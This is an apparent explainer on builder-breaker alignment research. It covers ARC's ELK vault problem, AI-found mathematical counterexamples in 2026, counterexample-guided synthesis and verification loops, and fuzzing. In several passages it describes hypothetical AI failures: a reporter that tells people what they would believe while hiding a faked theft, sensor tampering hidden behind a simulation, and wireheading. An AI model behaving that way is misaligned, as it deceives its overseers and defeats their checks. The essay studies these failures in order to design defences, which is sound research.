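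Cryptographers specify this in a threat model, which sets out in advance what the attacker knows, can access and can compute. In Katz and Lindell's general definition, a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The attacker might only be able to read encrypted messages, or might also be able to choose messages and have them encrypted. The limit on computation might be decades on a supercomputer. The attacker can use any strategy within these limits, because nobody can foresee every strategy attackers will think of. Companies that hire people to break into their systems agree on similar limits.

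According to Christiano, cryptographers first worked by telling stories about how someone learns something about your secret, and the formal definitions emerged gradually. He takes this as some evidence that alignment researchers can make progress with informal stories too.

A threat model can leave out an attack that happens in practice. Cryptographers had proved some encryption schemes secure, but attackers worked out the keys from smart cards running those schemes by measuring how much power the cards used while encrypting. The proofs were correct, but the definition of security they relied on did not include an attacker who could measure power. Katz and Lindell still think the definition was useful, because it let people see what had gone wrong and then either extend the definition or change the hardware.

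The choice of standard can decide who wins. Under the worst-case standard, ARC's example of tampering that relies on undiscovered physics counts, because it contradicts nothing anyone knows. In Demski's version, the builder could reply that the AI won't discover physics that people can't follow, but would have to defend that assumption. If the threat model limits the AI to known physics, the scenario doesn't count and the scheme might pass. But people could then rely on the scheme only while the AI stayed within that limit, and they may not know when the AI has exceeded it. Whoever writes the request should therefore say which standard applies, because an AI that is only told to find a "plausible" failure has to decide for itself what is plausible.

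### Attacking an assumption or a step

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the breaker's job is to show that an assumption is implausible or to find a hole in the argument by describing a case that seems to fit all the assumptions but still ends badly.

Several proposals for the vault rested on assumptions that a breaker can attack directly. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes two of them. One is that if the AI tampers with one sensor, people could notice by using another sensor or running an experiment. The other is that hidden tampering will resemble tampering that people can see, perhaps because both exploit the same unknown physics. The features that ARC later listed for its contest contradict both assumptions. After the tampering, the camera and the controls might be connected only to a convincing simulation, so nothing people did next would reveal the problem.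 The hidden tampering might also have nothing in common with the kind people can see.

A breaker can attack an assumption without predicting that it will be false. Demski's example is wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Breakers mention it often because many plans assume it won't happen, though a newcomer might think they are confident it will. If a plan relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker should ask what happens if it doesn't.

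In ARC's first round, the breaker used the human simulator to attack a step in the builder's argument. The breaker accepted the assumption that people label the easy cases correctly, but disputed that a reporter that is right in the easy cases will therefore be honest in the hard ones. A builder can try to repair the argument by giving more detail or by stating another assumption, which the breaker can then attack.

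It helps to know whether the breaker has attacked an assumption or a step in the builder's argument. If the target is an assumption, the players need to discuss how plausible it is, and other schemes that share it may have the same problem. A faulty step leaves the builder without an argument even if all the assumptions are true.

### A complete request

In one of ARC's failed strategies for the vault, the builder penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. The penalty is meant to fall on the human simulator, which reads only the videos and the planned actions and so would work with many predictors. The direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether that predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would give nonsense if someone rearranged the variables.

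A request to an AI breaker could read:

> Find one situation in which the following scheme fails. A predictor has learned to predict what a vault's camera will show. We train a reporter to read the predictor's calculations and answer questions about the vault. People label only cases in which they are sure what happened. Training minimises the reporter's errors plus a penalty. The penalty is larger if the reporter takes longer to describe, and larger if its answers would look plausible to people when we connect it to many different predictors. Assume that the labels contain no mistakes, that the predictor reasons with a network of variables, which can be any size, and that for each question we ask, some function of those variables gives the right answer. We want the reporter to answer from what the predictor has computed, even when people can't follow what happened. The argument that it will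 do so has three steps: (a) a reporter that predicts what people would believe works with many predictors, so it gets a large penalty; (b) an honest reporter works with very few, so it gets a small one; (c) training therefore produces the honest reporter. The scheme fails if the reporter understands a question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer, although the predictor has computed the right one. You can use any scenario that is consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. You can dispute an assumption, but say so. Do not use arbitrary exceptions, such as a reporter that fails only in one particular year, and do not leave anything vague that you could not make precise if we asked. Give your answer in four fields: (1) the scenario, including how the predictor works, which reporter training produces, and a question that it answers wrongly; (2) any assumption you dispute or have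 added; (3) which of steps (a), (b) and (c) fails, and why; and (4) the calculation or experiment that could show you are wrong with the least work. If you cannot find a counterexample, say so instead of sending a weaker objection.

ARC's own counterexample would fit this form. Its predictor models the vault atom by atom. There are a huge number of atoms, but they all follow the same few laws, so the predictor has a short description, which the bad reporter has memorised. Before answering, the reporter quickly checks that it is connected to the right predictor. If it is, it gives the answer that a person who saw the video would believe, and if not, it answers with nonsense. When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the reporter therefore answers that the diamond is still there.

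Under "assumptions used", the breaker would dispute no assumptions. It would add that the predictor is simple to describe and that translating from atoms to diamonds is complicated, so the bad reporter is shorter than the honest one even with the memorised description. Step (a) fails because this reporter predicts what people would believe and works with only one predictor. A reviewer could check that claim without understanding the rest of the scenario.

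To test the counterexample, someone could write both reporters by hand for a small simulated world and calculate each one's penalty. If the honest reporter's penalty were smaller, the counterexample would fail in that world. ARC gave contestants similar advice. Anyone who proposed such a penalty was supposed to have in mind at least one concrete case, with all the known difficulties, where they could confirm that the penalty favoured the honest reporter.

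## How AI finds counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have to argue about whether a counterexample is plausible, because a conjecture is precise about what would refute it and a calculation or proof can check the counterexample. In 2026 AI systems refuted several well-known conjectures, and the prompts, running times and failed attempts are public for some of them. These cases show what an AI breaker can do under good conditions.

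Earlier systems needed more help. In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and edges. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the general method, in which a program decides whether to connect each pair of points and its main reward is the amount by which the finished graph violates the conjecture. Someone has to design that reward for each conjecture. Google DeepMind's FunSearch later used a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects, and separate code scored the results. The language models of 2026 can often work from the conjecture alone, reasoning about it in words and writing their own code to test ideas.

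### Three points that land in the same place

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near a point, and is zero where the map flattens space. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere always has a polynomial inverse, meaning a polynomial map that undoes it. The question applies to any number of variables. Mathematicians had proved that the answer is yes for polynomials of degree at most 2, and for polynomials in two variables of degree up to 100.

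They also knew that a counterexample needed a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant and at least two points that the map sends to the same place. The second requirement follows from a theorem, cited in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), that a polynomial map on complex space has a polynomial inverse if it never sends two points to the same place.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, posted such a map on X. As Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, Alpöge had found it with the model Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the football World Cup final. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

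- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is a polynomial, and when you multiply it out, every term cancels except −2. This is easy to check at the origin, because the map near there is approximately (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2. Elsewhere the algebra is longer but routine.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that land together: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For the first point, x and y are zero, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second, xy is −3/2, which makes both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal to −1/2. The three coordinates are then:

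- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point has the same x and y with their signs reversed. This leaves the first coordinate of the output unchanged and reverses the signs of the other two, which are zero. All three points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to three different points.

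Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result almost immediately with the proof checker Isabelle. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July, verifies the determinant, the three points and the absence of a polynomial inverse. It also verifies that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-variable case was still open in November, according to *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (2026).

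Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the fact that no coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. He therefore begins with a coordinate that is such a product, x(1 + xy + x²z), and looks for two others that keep the determinant constant. Choosing the simplest option at each step leads to Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates.

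The mathematics is elementary, but van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed, and a former student had given him a hint by pointing out that the third coordinate of Alpöge's map is a product. Someone who tried the same steps in 2025 would have had little reason to continue after a few failures.

### Seven points and eight routings

The search for a counterexample to Michel Goemans's unsplittable-flow conjecture is better documented. Suppose a depot sends orders through a network to several customers. A plan that splits orders over several routes is easier to calculate, but each order may have to stay in one piece. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved that you can turn any split plan into an unsplit one without increasing the load on any link by more than the size of the largest order. Goemans conjectured that you can do this without increasing the total cost either. Mathematicians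 had proved several special cases, which made the conjecture look plausible.

In July 2026 Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample from ChatGPT to Goemans's unsplittable-flow conjecture. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduce the four prompts in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*. The first asked for a structured counterexample to the general case and told the model to make a breakthrough. The second told it to continue until it had a complete counterexample. The third asked for a clear strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem, and the fourth said that there had been enough partial results. Apart from stating the problem, the prompts contained almost no mathematics. The model spent 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes on the four answers.

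The network it returned has seven points: the depot (s), three junctions (u, v and w) and three customers. Each customer has one route that costs money and one that is free.

| Customer | Order | Paid route | Price per unit | Free route | Split plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | s → 1 | 2 | s → u → v → 1 | 10 paid, 5 free |
| 2 | 10 | s → 2 | 3 | s → u → v → w → 2 | 6 paid, 4 free |
| 3 | 15 | s → u → 3 | 2 | s → u → v → w → 3 | 10 paid, 5 free |

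The split plan costs 2 × 10 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 10 = 58. It puts 24 units on the link from s to u, 14 from u to v, and 9 from v to w. The largest order is 15, so an unsplit plan may put at most 39, 29 and 24 units on these links. Sending any whole order by its paid route costs 30. Each of the three customers has two routes, so there are eight unsplit plans.

| Customers on the free route | Overloaded link | Cost |
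|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 |
| 1 | None | 60 |
| 2 | None | 60 |
| 3 | None | 60 |
| 1 and 2 | s to u: 40, limit 39 | 30 |
| 1 and 3 | u to v: 30, limit 29 | 30 |
| 2 and 3 | v to w: 25, limit 24 | 30 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | All three links | 0 |

Every plan that costs less than 60 breaks a limit, so no permitted plan is as cheap as the split plan. This is because only one whole order can travel free, which saves 30. The split plan sends 1/3 of the first order, 2/5 of the second and 1/3 of the third by the free routes. These fractions add up to 16/15 of an order, so the split plan saves 32.

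Anyone can check this counterexample in a few minutes, but the model took more than five hours to find it. In the first round, it designed small pieces of network, each meant to stop certain routes from being used together. When it tried to connect them, the connections created extra routes, so the pieces no longer worked as intended. It reported testing 7,248 small networks and 378 larger random ones without success. In the next two rounds, it derived some restrictions on possible counterexamples, for example that their orders cannot all be the same size.

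The model produced the seven-point network in the fourth round, and the public record doesn't show how it did so. The model then gave customers 1 and 3 equal orders and equal free shares, which reduced the rest of the problem to three inequalities. Ge and colleagues later proved that these inequalities are exactly the conditions for a counterexample when the two customers are treated alike.

They also calculated how rare such counterexamples are. Even on the right network, with charges only on the three paid links, valid combinations of order sizes, splits and prices fill about one part in 1.2 million of the normalised space. A computer could still find one, since it can check eight routings very quickly. But someone starting from scratch also has to choose the network. Seven labelled points allow 2⁴² networks of one-way links, or about two million if the points have a fixed order and every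 link must go forward.

When the researchers gave a later version of ChatGPT their theory of why the example works, it found six more counterexamples on the same network in about 25 minutes. They then asked for one on a "genuinely different" network. The answer was valid, but its network was Rybin's with an extra customer and junction. The model returned a network without Rybin's inside it only after they had defined precisely what counted as an extension. In a further search, it found counterexamples starting from 94 differently shaped trees.

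A person who asks an AI for a class-level counterexample to an alignment scheme could run into the same problem. The AI may return small variations on a well-known failure, so the person has to specify what would count as a new failure.

### When the counterexample needs a proof

Other refutations from 2026 can't be checked by trying a few cases. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

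In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues explain the AI proof. You can derive Erdős's grid from a simple number system, the whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. The AI proof uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems and projects points from each onto the plane. It shows that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

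No one could confirm this by drawing the points and counting. In the mathematicians' simplified version, one explicit choice gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs doesn't reach 2n until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, one of the nine, obtained a separate bound in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), but confirming it also requires a proof.

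The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. Its written reasoning included the idea that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous algebraic complexity, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Many of the ingredients were already in the literature, but nobody had combined them in this way. This may be partly because most experts, as Alon and colleagues suggest, believed the conjecture.

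A second system later used the same central construction. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a set of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, they carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and produced a 22-page draft. The people who ran the system already knew that the conjecture was false, so they had good reason to run it for 15 rounds.

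In another case, the AI was working on a different task. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the standard algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the standard algorithm takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists hypothesised that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

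Claude discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on the assumption that a related problem is hard. The model found a faster algorithm for that problem, first for average cases and then for the worst case, producing 16 million tokens (pieces of text) without human input. In terms of the builder-breaker game, the model refuted the main assumption of the scheme it had been asked to check.

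The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only a small share of the entries in the result matters. Older methods divide the multiplication into smaller and smaller ones and compute every entry. The new one skips the smaller multiplications that don't contribute to a wanted entry. The two authors had tried this idea before with different starting formulas and failed. It works with a formula that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, because the wanted entries share so many of their smaller multiplications.

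This algorithm refuted a group of hypotheses. Researchers had spent years proving that a faster solution to one problem would give a faster solution to another, mainly as evidence that all of them were hard. Because of those proofs, the new algorithm also gives faster algorithms for many of the other problems. For some problems, though, the proofs show only that solving them faster would speed up the problem this algorithm solves, not the reverse. No one has a faster method for deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, for example, but the old evidence that none exists is gone. Similarly, if several alignment schemes shared a refuted assumption, some would fail and others would only lose the argument for them.

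The evidence for the result is its proof, which Claude also formalised in Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle. Running the algorithm would not confirm the result, because its advantage appears only on enormous inputs.

### How often the search succeeds

Collections of successes, like individual famous cases, provide little evidence about the success rate. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) presents more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro models over 12 months, mostly to problems that only specialists know. Many are easy to check. One problem, from 2009, is whether certain coefficients of a polynomial always stay below a limit. The model found a polynomial with a coefficient of 7,125, above the limit of 6,405 (5 × 1,281). Another counterexample refutes a statement that had appeared in a paper as a theorem. In a third case, a model from a different company had to correct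 the original answer.

To estimate a success rate, researchers have to choose the problems before they know the results. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took one conjecture at random from each of 200 recent mathematics papers. They gave all 200 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The later models also received the earlier attempts. Together, the models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, and left 75 unresolved. The median attempt cost about $0.40 to $1.70, depending on the model.

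The 35% rate for counterexamples is an upper estimate of how often the models refuted what the mathematicians meant. New copies of the same models reviewed the answers and accepted 84% of the proposed proofs and counterexamples, but no experts checked them. The reviewing models classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as standard examples that a specialist would try first. A significant share seemed to work because the conjecture omitted a condition. One used a graph with a single point, and another a group with a single element. Some answers also explained how to amend the conjecture to rule out the counterexample.

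AI succeeds much less often on problems that many people have already tried to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures, which Thomas Bloom selected from the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300, and Lean checked every submission. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. The other four models resolved none.

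Extra attempts and larger budgets raised Astra's total to three proofs and two disproofs, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the disproofs settles a question that Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved in two of its four attempts that the largest number can be smaller than any such fraction. It disproved another conjecture in all six attempts, so the evidence that a single failed run provides varies by problem.

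The two studies chose problems in nearly opposite ways. The random sample included many conjectures that perhaps nobody had seriously tried to refute, while Bloom left out problems that people or AI systems had already solved. A newly proposed alignment scheme is probably more like the conjectures in the random sample. If so, an AI has a fair chance of quickly finding a fault in it, but the fault may be in the wording.

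### What these problems offered the search

Goemans's conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture both have exact statements, and a counterexample to either is an object that someone can write down and test with a short calculation. The model working on Goemans's conjecture could therefore discard thousands of candidates without a person checking them.

Many mathematical problems lack the last two. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Even a disproof can require one. The conjecture disproved in all six attempts was that certain infinite graphs exist, so Astra had to prove that they don't. Proof checkers can make up for the missing calculation, but only if someone has translated the statement into their formal language.

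The builder of an alignment scheme can write down the training procedure, the loss and the penalties exactly, as in the request about the vault. But there is no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" that the diamond is gone. Even an exact statement can allow useless answers, such as the graph with a single point, which helps as little as the reporter that says "banana" in 2022.

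As in mathematics, an AI asked to find a counterexample to an alignment scheme can construct one explicitly if the scheme is small enough, but it cannot write out a future AI system and the world around it.

Alignment schemes mostly lack a test that takes little compute. An AI could try thousands of reporters against the penalty in a small simulated vault, but finding out which reporter training produces requires training one, which takes more compute. No calculation can establish that the small vault resembles a powerful AI in the ways that matter. Proofs or scores can settle ARC's questions about matrices and random networks, but those questions cover only parts of a scheme. A builder who wants a search like the one that refuted Goemans's conjecture has to find such a part and leave the rest to argument or experiment.

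## Automatic loops that propose, refute and revise

A counterexample usually settles a conjecture, but a builder whose scheme has failed still wants a scheme that works. Computer scientists have automated the cycle of proposing, refuting and revising for small programs. One part of the software proposes a program, another looks for an input on which the program fails, and each failure limits what the first part can propose next.

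### Filling in the blanks of a program

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes such a loop. The programmer writes a slow but clear version of a program, which serves as the specification, and a fast version with some of the numbers left blank, called a sketch. The software fills in the blanks so that both versions give the same output on every input.

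In one of their examples, the program has to mark the rightmost 0 in a string of binary digits. For 10100111, the answer is 00001000. The programmer guesses that a fast program could compute two results from the input and keep only the 1s they share. The first result comes from adding some number to the input and flipping every digit, and the second from adding another number to the original input. The software finds that the first number is 0 and the second is 1.

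The general problem is to find a design d such that the specification holds for every input x:

∃d ∀x: φ(d, x)

Here φ(d, x) means that d does the right thing on x. An alignment scheme's claim has the same form, with situations in place of inputs. Trying every design on every input would take far too long, so the software does the following:

1. It picks a random input and puts it on a list.
2. The synthesiser looks for a design that works on every input on the list. If there is none, the sketch cannot be completed and the loop stops.
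3. The verifier looks for an input on which this design fails. If there is none, the design is correct and the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, the software adds the failing input to the list and goes back to step 2.

If the loop stops at step 2, the listed inputs together are a class-level counterexample, because every design the sketch allows fails on at least one of them. The method became known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), the name Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík use in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*.

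The list can stay short. One of the 2006 sketches was for a program that reverses a string of 64 binary digits. The program has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, but the loop completed the sketch in 59 rounds. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of rounds grew with the number of unknown digits in the sketch, not with the number of possible inputs. Their largest sketch, for the encryption standard AES, had 32,768 unknown binary digits. Each counterexample helped determine only a few of them, so the loop took 655 rounds and a little over an hour. The finished program was less than 10% slower than one experts had optimised by hand.

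### A loop small enough to follow by hand

Suppose the problem is to find the least c such that x(10 − x) ≤ c for every whole number x from 0 to 10. The synthesiser always proposes the smallest c that fits the list of counterexamples. The list starts empty, so the first proposal is 0. The verifier tries x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns the first x that fails.

| Proposed c | Counterexample x | Value of x(10 − x) |
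|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 | 21 |
| 21 | 4 | 24 |
| 24 | 5 | 25 |
| 25 | None | – |

The answer is 25. It must be the least valid c, because the synthesiser never proposes more than the counterexamples require.

If the verifier returns the worst failure instead of the first one, it returns x = 5 straight away. The synthesiser then proposes 25, and the next check finds no failures, so the loop takes two checks instead of six. Every counterexample in the slow run was valid, but the first four ruled out less than x = 5 did. The number of rounds therefore depends on how much each counterexample rules out.

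Jha and Seshia (2014) asked in *Are There Good Mistakes?* whether better counterexamples could also let the loop solve problems it otherwise couldn't. They studied minimal counterexamples, which, like those in the table, come first in some fixed order. Engineers often prefer small counterexamples because they make a fault easier to locate. Jha and Seshia showed that a loop given only minimal counterexamples can solve the same classes of problems as one given arbitrary ones.

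Someone who asks an AI breaker for the simplest failure of an alignment scheme could end up with a slow run like the one in the table. They would fix a small flaw, receive a slightly larger one, and repeat. Asking for the counterexample that rules out the largest number of alternative schemes may be better.

Sometimes no counterexample rules out much. Suppose a lock opens with one of 1,000 combinations, or is broken and opens with none. To show that it is broken, you have to show that all 1,000 combinations fail, because each failure rules out only one possibility. In learning theory, the teaching dimension is the number of examples an ideal teacher needs in the worst case. Jha and Seshia show in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) that no choice of counterexamples can guarantee fewer rounds than this. They also prove that solving a problem with the fewest questions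 is NP-hard, so a verifier that always chose the best counterexamples could take far too long.

### When the loop stops and when to trust it

Jha and Seshia treat CEGIS as one example of oracle-guided synthesis, in which a learner proposes designs and an oracle answers questions about them. The oracle can be any program or person, so the term is broader than "oracle AI".

The loop is certain to stop if there are finitely many designs and every answer rules out at least one. The 2006 version is also certain to stop because it has finitely many inputs. Without such a limit, the loop may run forever. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 10, including fractions, and the verifier returns 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, each time halving the distance to 5. Every counterexample is valid, and the synthesiser's proposals improve from 24 to 24.75 to 24.9375, but they never reach 25, so none is correct.

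The loop's answer is reliable only if the verifier is. A false counterexample can rule out a correct design. For example, if the verifier miscalculated 5 × 5 as 30, the loop would reject 25. The verifier must also find a failure whenever there is one. If it only checked x from 0 to 3, the loop would accept 21.

Jha and Seshia distinguish two kinds of query that a learner can make. In a correctness query, the oracle must either confirm that the design is correct or return a counterexample. In a counterexample query, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one, and otherwise reports only that it found none. The loop can use either kind, but only a correctness query can guarantee that the final design is correct.

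Many practical verifiers look only for failures below a certain size. Jha and Seshia proved that a fixed limit reduces the range of problems the loop can solve. But if the learner has little memory, a limit set by the largest correct example so far makes some otherwise unsolvable problems solvable. The verifier's answers then depend on which examples have appeared, so the learner can submit made-up designs to recover examples it no longer stores.

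When checking a design against the specification is impractical, the learner can request a distinguishing input. The oracle searches for a second design that also fits all the examples, and an input on which the two designs differ. The learner then requests the correct output for that input. A theft hidden by a perfect fake distinguishes ARC's direct translator from its human simulator, but the method fails there because the people who label the data would give the wrong answer.

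### Failures of the model that are not failures of the system

Checking a real system completely is often impossible. A chip with 500 one-bit memory cells can have 2⁵⁰⁰ states, far too many to examine one by one. Engineers can merge similar states to get a smaller model, but the model may then fail in ways that the chip can't. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) addresses this problem with a method usually called CEGAR.

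Their first example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The engineers want to prove that it will always turn red again. Suppose their model merges green and yellow into a single state called "go". The real light can move from green to yellow, so the model can move from "go" to "go" and can repeat that move forever. The check reports this endless run as a counterexample, but it is spurious because the real light always turns red after yellow.

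The method has four steps:

1. Build a simplified model that can do everything the real system can do, and possibly more.
2. Check the model. If the model has the desired property, the real system has it too, because every real behaviour is also in the model.
3. If the check finds a counterexample, replay it on the real system. If it also works there, report it.
4. If it doesn't, find the step at which the replay fails, split the merged state responsible, and go back to step 2.

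Another of their examples shows how the replay works. A system has twelve states, which the model merges into four groups: 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. The counterexample passes through the groups in order. The replay starts with states 1, 2 and 3, continues to 4, 5 and 6, and then reaches only state 9. It stops there because the only way into the last group is from state 7. The method therefore puts 7 and 9 into separate groups, which removes the false path.

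Since the real system has finitely many states, the splitting has to end, either with a real counterexample or with a proof that there is none. Clarke and colleagues proved this for properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops. They also tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 memory cells. Two other model checkers had failed to verify the processor, but after three refinements the method found a bug that nobody had noticed.

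Alignment researchers also use simplified models, but passing a test in one is usually weaker evidence than it is in CEGAR. ARC's Bayes-net test case, for example, covers only one way a predictor could work, so a reporter that is honest there might not be honest with a predictor that works differently. For a pass to carry over to real predictors, the model would have to include everything a real predictor could do.

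### Loops that include neural networks

The part that proposes designs does not have to be reliable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes loops in which a neural network proposes an answer and an exact formal verifier checks it. These loops have worked on many problems even though the network is imprecise.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use such a loop to train controllers in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. In one task, a small network with 177 parameters has to balance a pendulum upright. A second function, called a Lyapunov function and usually also a network, provides the evidence that the controller works. It is similar to a measure of energy. It is zero when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and positive everywhere else. If it decreases at every time step, as required,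 the pendulum has to settle.

The software trains both parts while searching for the states where the function increases most. A solver then divides the whole region into cells and calculates an upper limit on the function's change in each cell. If every limit is below zero, the controller passes. Otherwise, the software adds the solver's counterexamples to the training data and trains again.

They tried six kinds of Lyapunov function on the pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a circular path, running each combination five times. The solver certified the controller within 15 minutes in 59 of the 60 runs. The average number of rounds ranged from 1 to 9.4, depending on the task and the kind of function. One kind, a network whose output always lies between two bowl-shaped surfaces, averaged only 1 round for the pendulum and 1.4 for the vehicle. So choosing the right set of designs to consider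 can save as many rounds as finding good counterexamples.

These results show that a system still has to be very small for a complete check. Each task has only two variables, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, and the equations of motion are known. The solver also skips a small area around the resting point, where the decrease is too close to zero to verify reliably, so the proof doesn't show that the pendulum comes exactly to rest.

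Language models can also propose the designs. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a model writes rules about who may access what in a computer system. A verifier compares the rules with a formal target and returns an access request that the rules wrongly allow or refuse, with an instruction to tighten or loosen them. In one run, the model's first rules stopped reviewers from reading their own reviews. The verifier returned one of the refused requests, and the model's second attempt passed all 79 checks.

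More informative feedback helped here too. The model solved 85 of 100 tasks with a single attempt and no feedback, 94 with the verifier's ordinary reports, and all 100 with the full feedback. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) goes further. When the model proposes a statement about a program and the check fails, the model has to write out a step-by-step proof. A second model translates the proof into logic so that the software can identify the faulty step.

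CEGIS relies on its synthesiser proposing only designs that handle every earlier counterexample, but a language model may fix the latest failure and bring back an old one. AutoCedar therefore checks every attempt against the whole target and tells the model if it keeps returning to earlier failures. Someone using a language model to build an alignment scheme should likewise test each new version against all earlier counterexamples.

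### What alignment lacks

Alignment researchers can't run such a loop on a whole scheme, partly because they have no formal specification of goals such as honest reporting. Even for access rules, which have a formal language, writing the specification is a major source of error. AutoCedar solved all 221 tasks that came with a formal target. In 200 other cases, it had to build the target from a written description. It returned rules in 197 of these, but only 178 sets of rules allowed exactly the right requests.

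In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants to let the members of her band download her new album. If the target only requires the user to have the role "band member", members of any band can download it. No later check can find this mistake, because the rules do exactly what the target requires. An alignment loop with a slightly wrong φ would have the same problem, and more rounds would only make the scheme fit the wrong φ better.

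Alignment also lacks a complete verifier. An AI breaker can find counterexamples but cannot confirm that a scheme is correct, so if it finds nothing, the loop ends without a guarantee. The solver for the pendulum can rule out failures because it covers every state in a two-dimensional region, but nobody can list every situation a future AI system might face.

The space of alignment schemes is not bounded either. A sketch has a fixed number of blanks, so the synthesiser can establish that no way of filling them works. But a builder can always change an alignment scheme in a way nobody has considered, so the process may never end, even if every counterexample is valid. ARC's list of nine properties worked much like the list in CEGIS, but when ARC runs out of strategies that fit its list, it can't tell whether none exists or nobody has thought of one yet.

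## Fuzzing, penetration tests and bug bounties as models for the search

Security testers also work without a complete verifier. They can't try every file a web browser might open or list every way into a company's network, but they still find serious flaws in both. Fuzzing, penetration tests and bug bounties organise this search in different ways. Each includes some way of deciding whether a tester has really found a flaw, which is the hardest part to copy for an alignment scheme.

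### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. A widely used fuzzer, AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), works roughly as follows:

1. The tester supplies some ordinary inputs, called seeds, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes the next input from the queue and shortens it as far as it can without changing what the program does.
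3. It makes many altered copies, called mutations, and runs the program on each one.
4. If a copy makes the program do something that no earlier input did, such as entering a new part of the code, the fuzzer adds that copy to the queue. This is coverage feedback.
5. If a copy crashes the program, the fuzzer saves it for the tester.
6. The fuzzer goes back to step 2.

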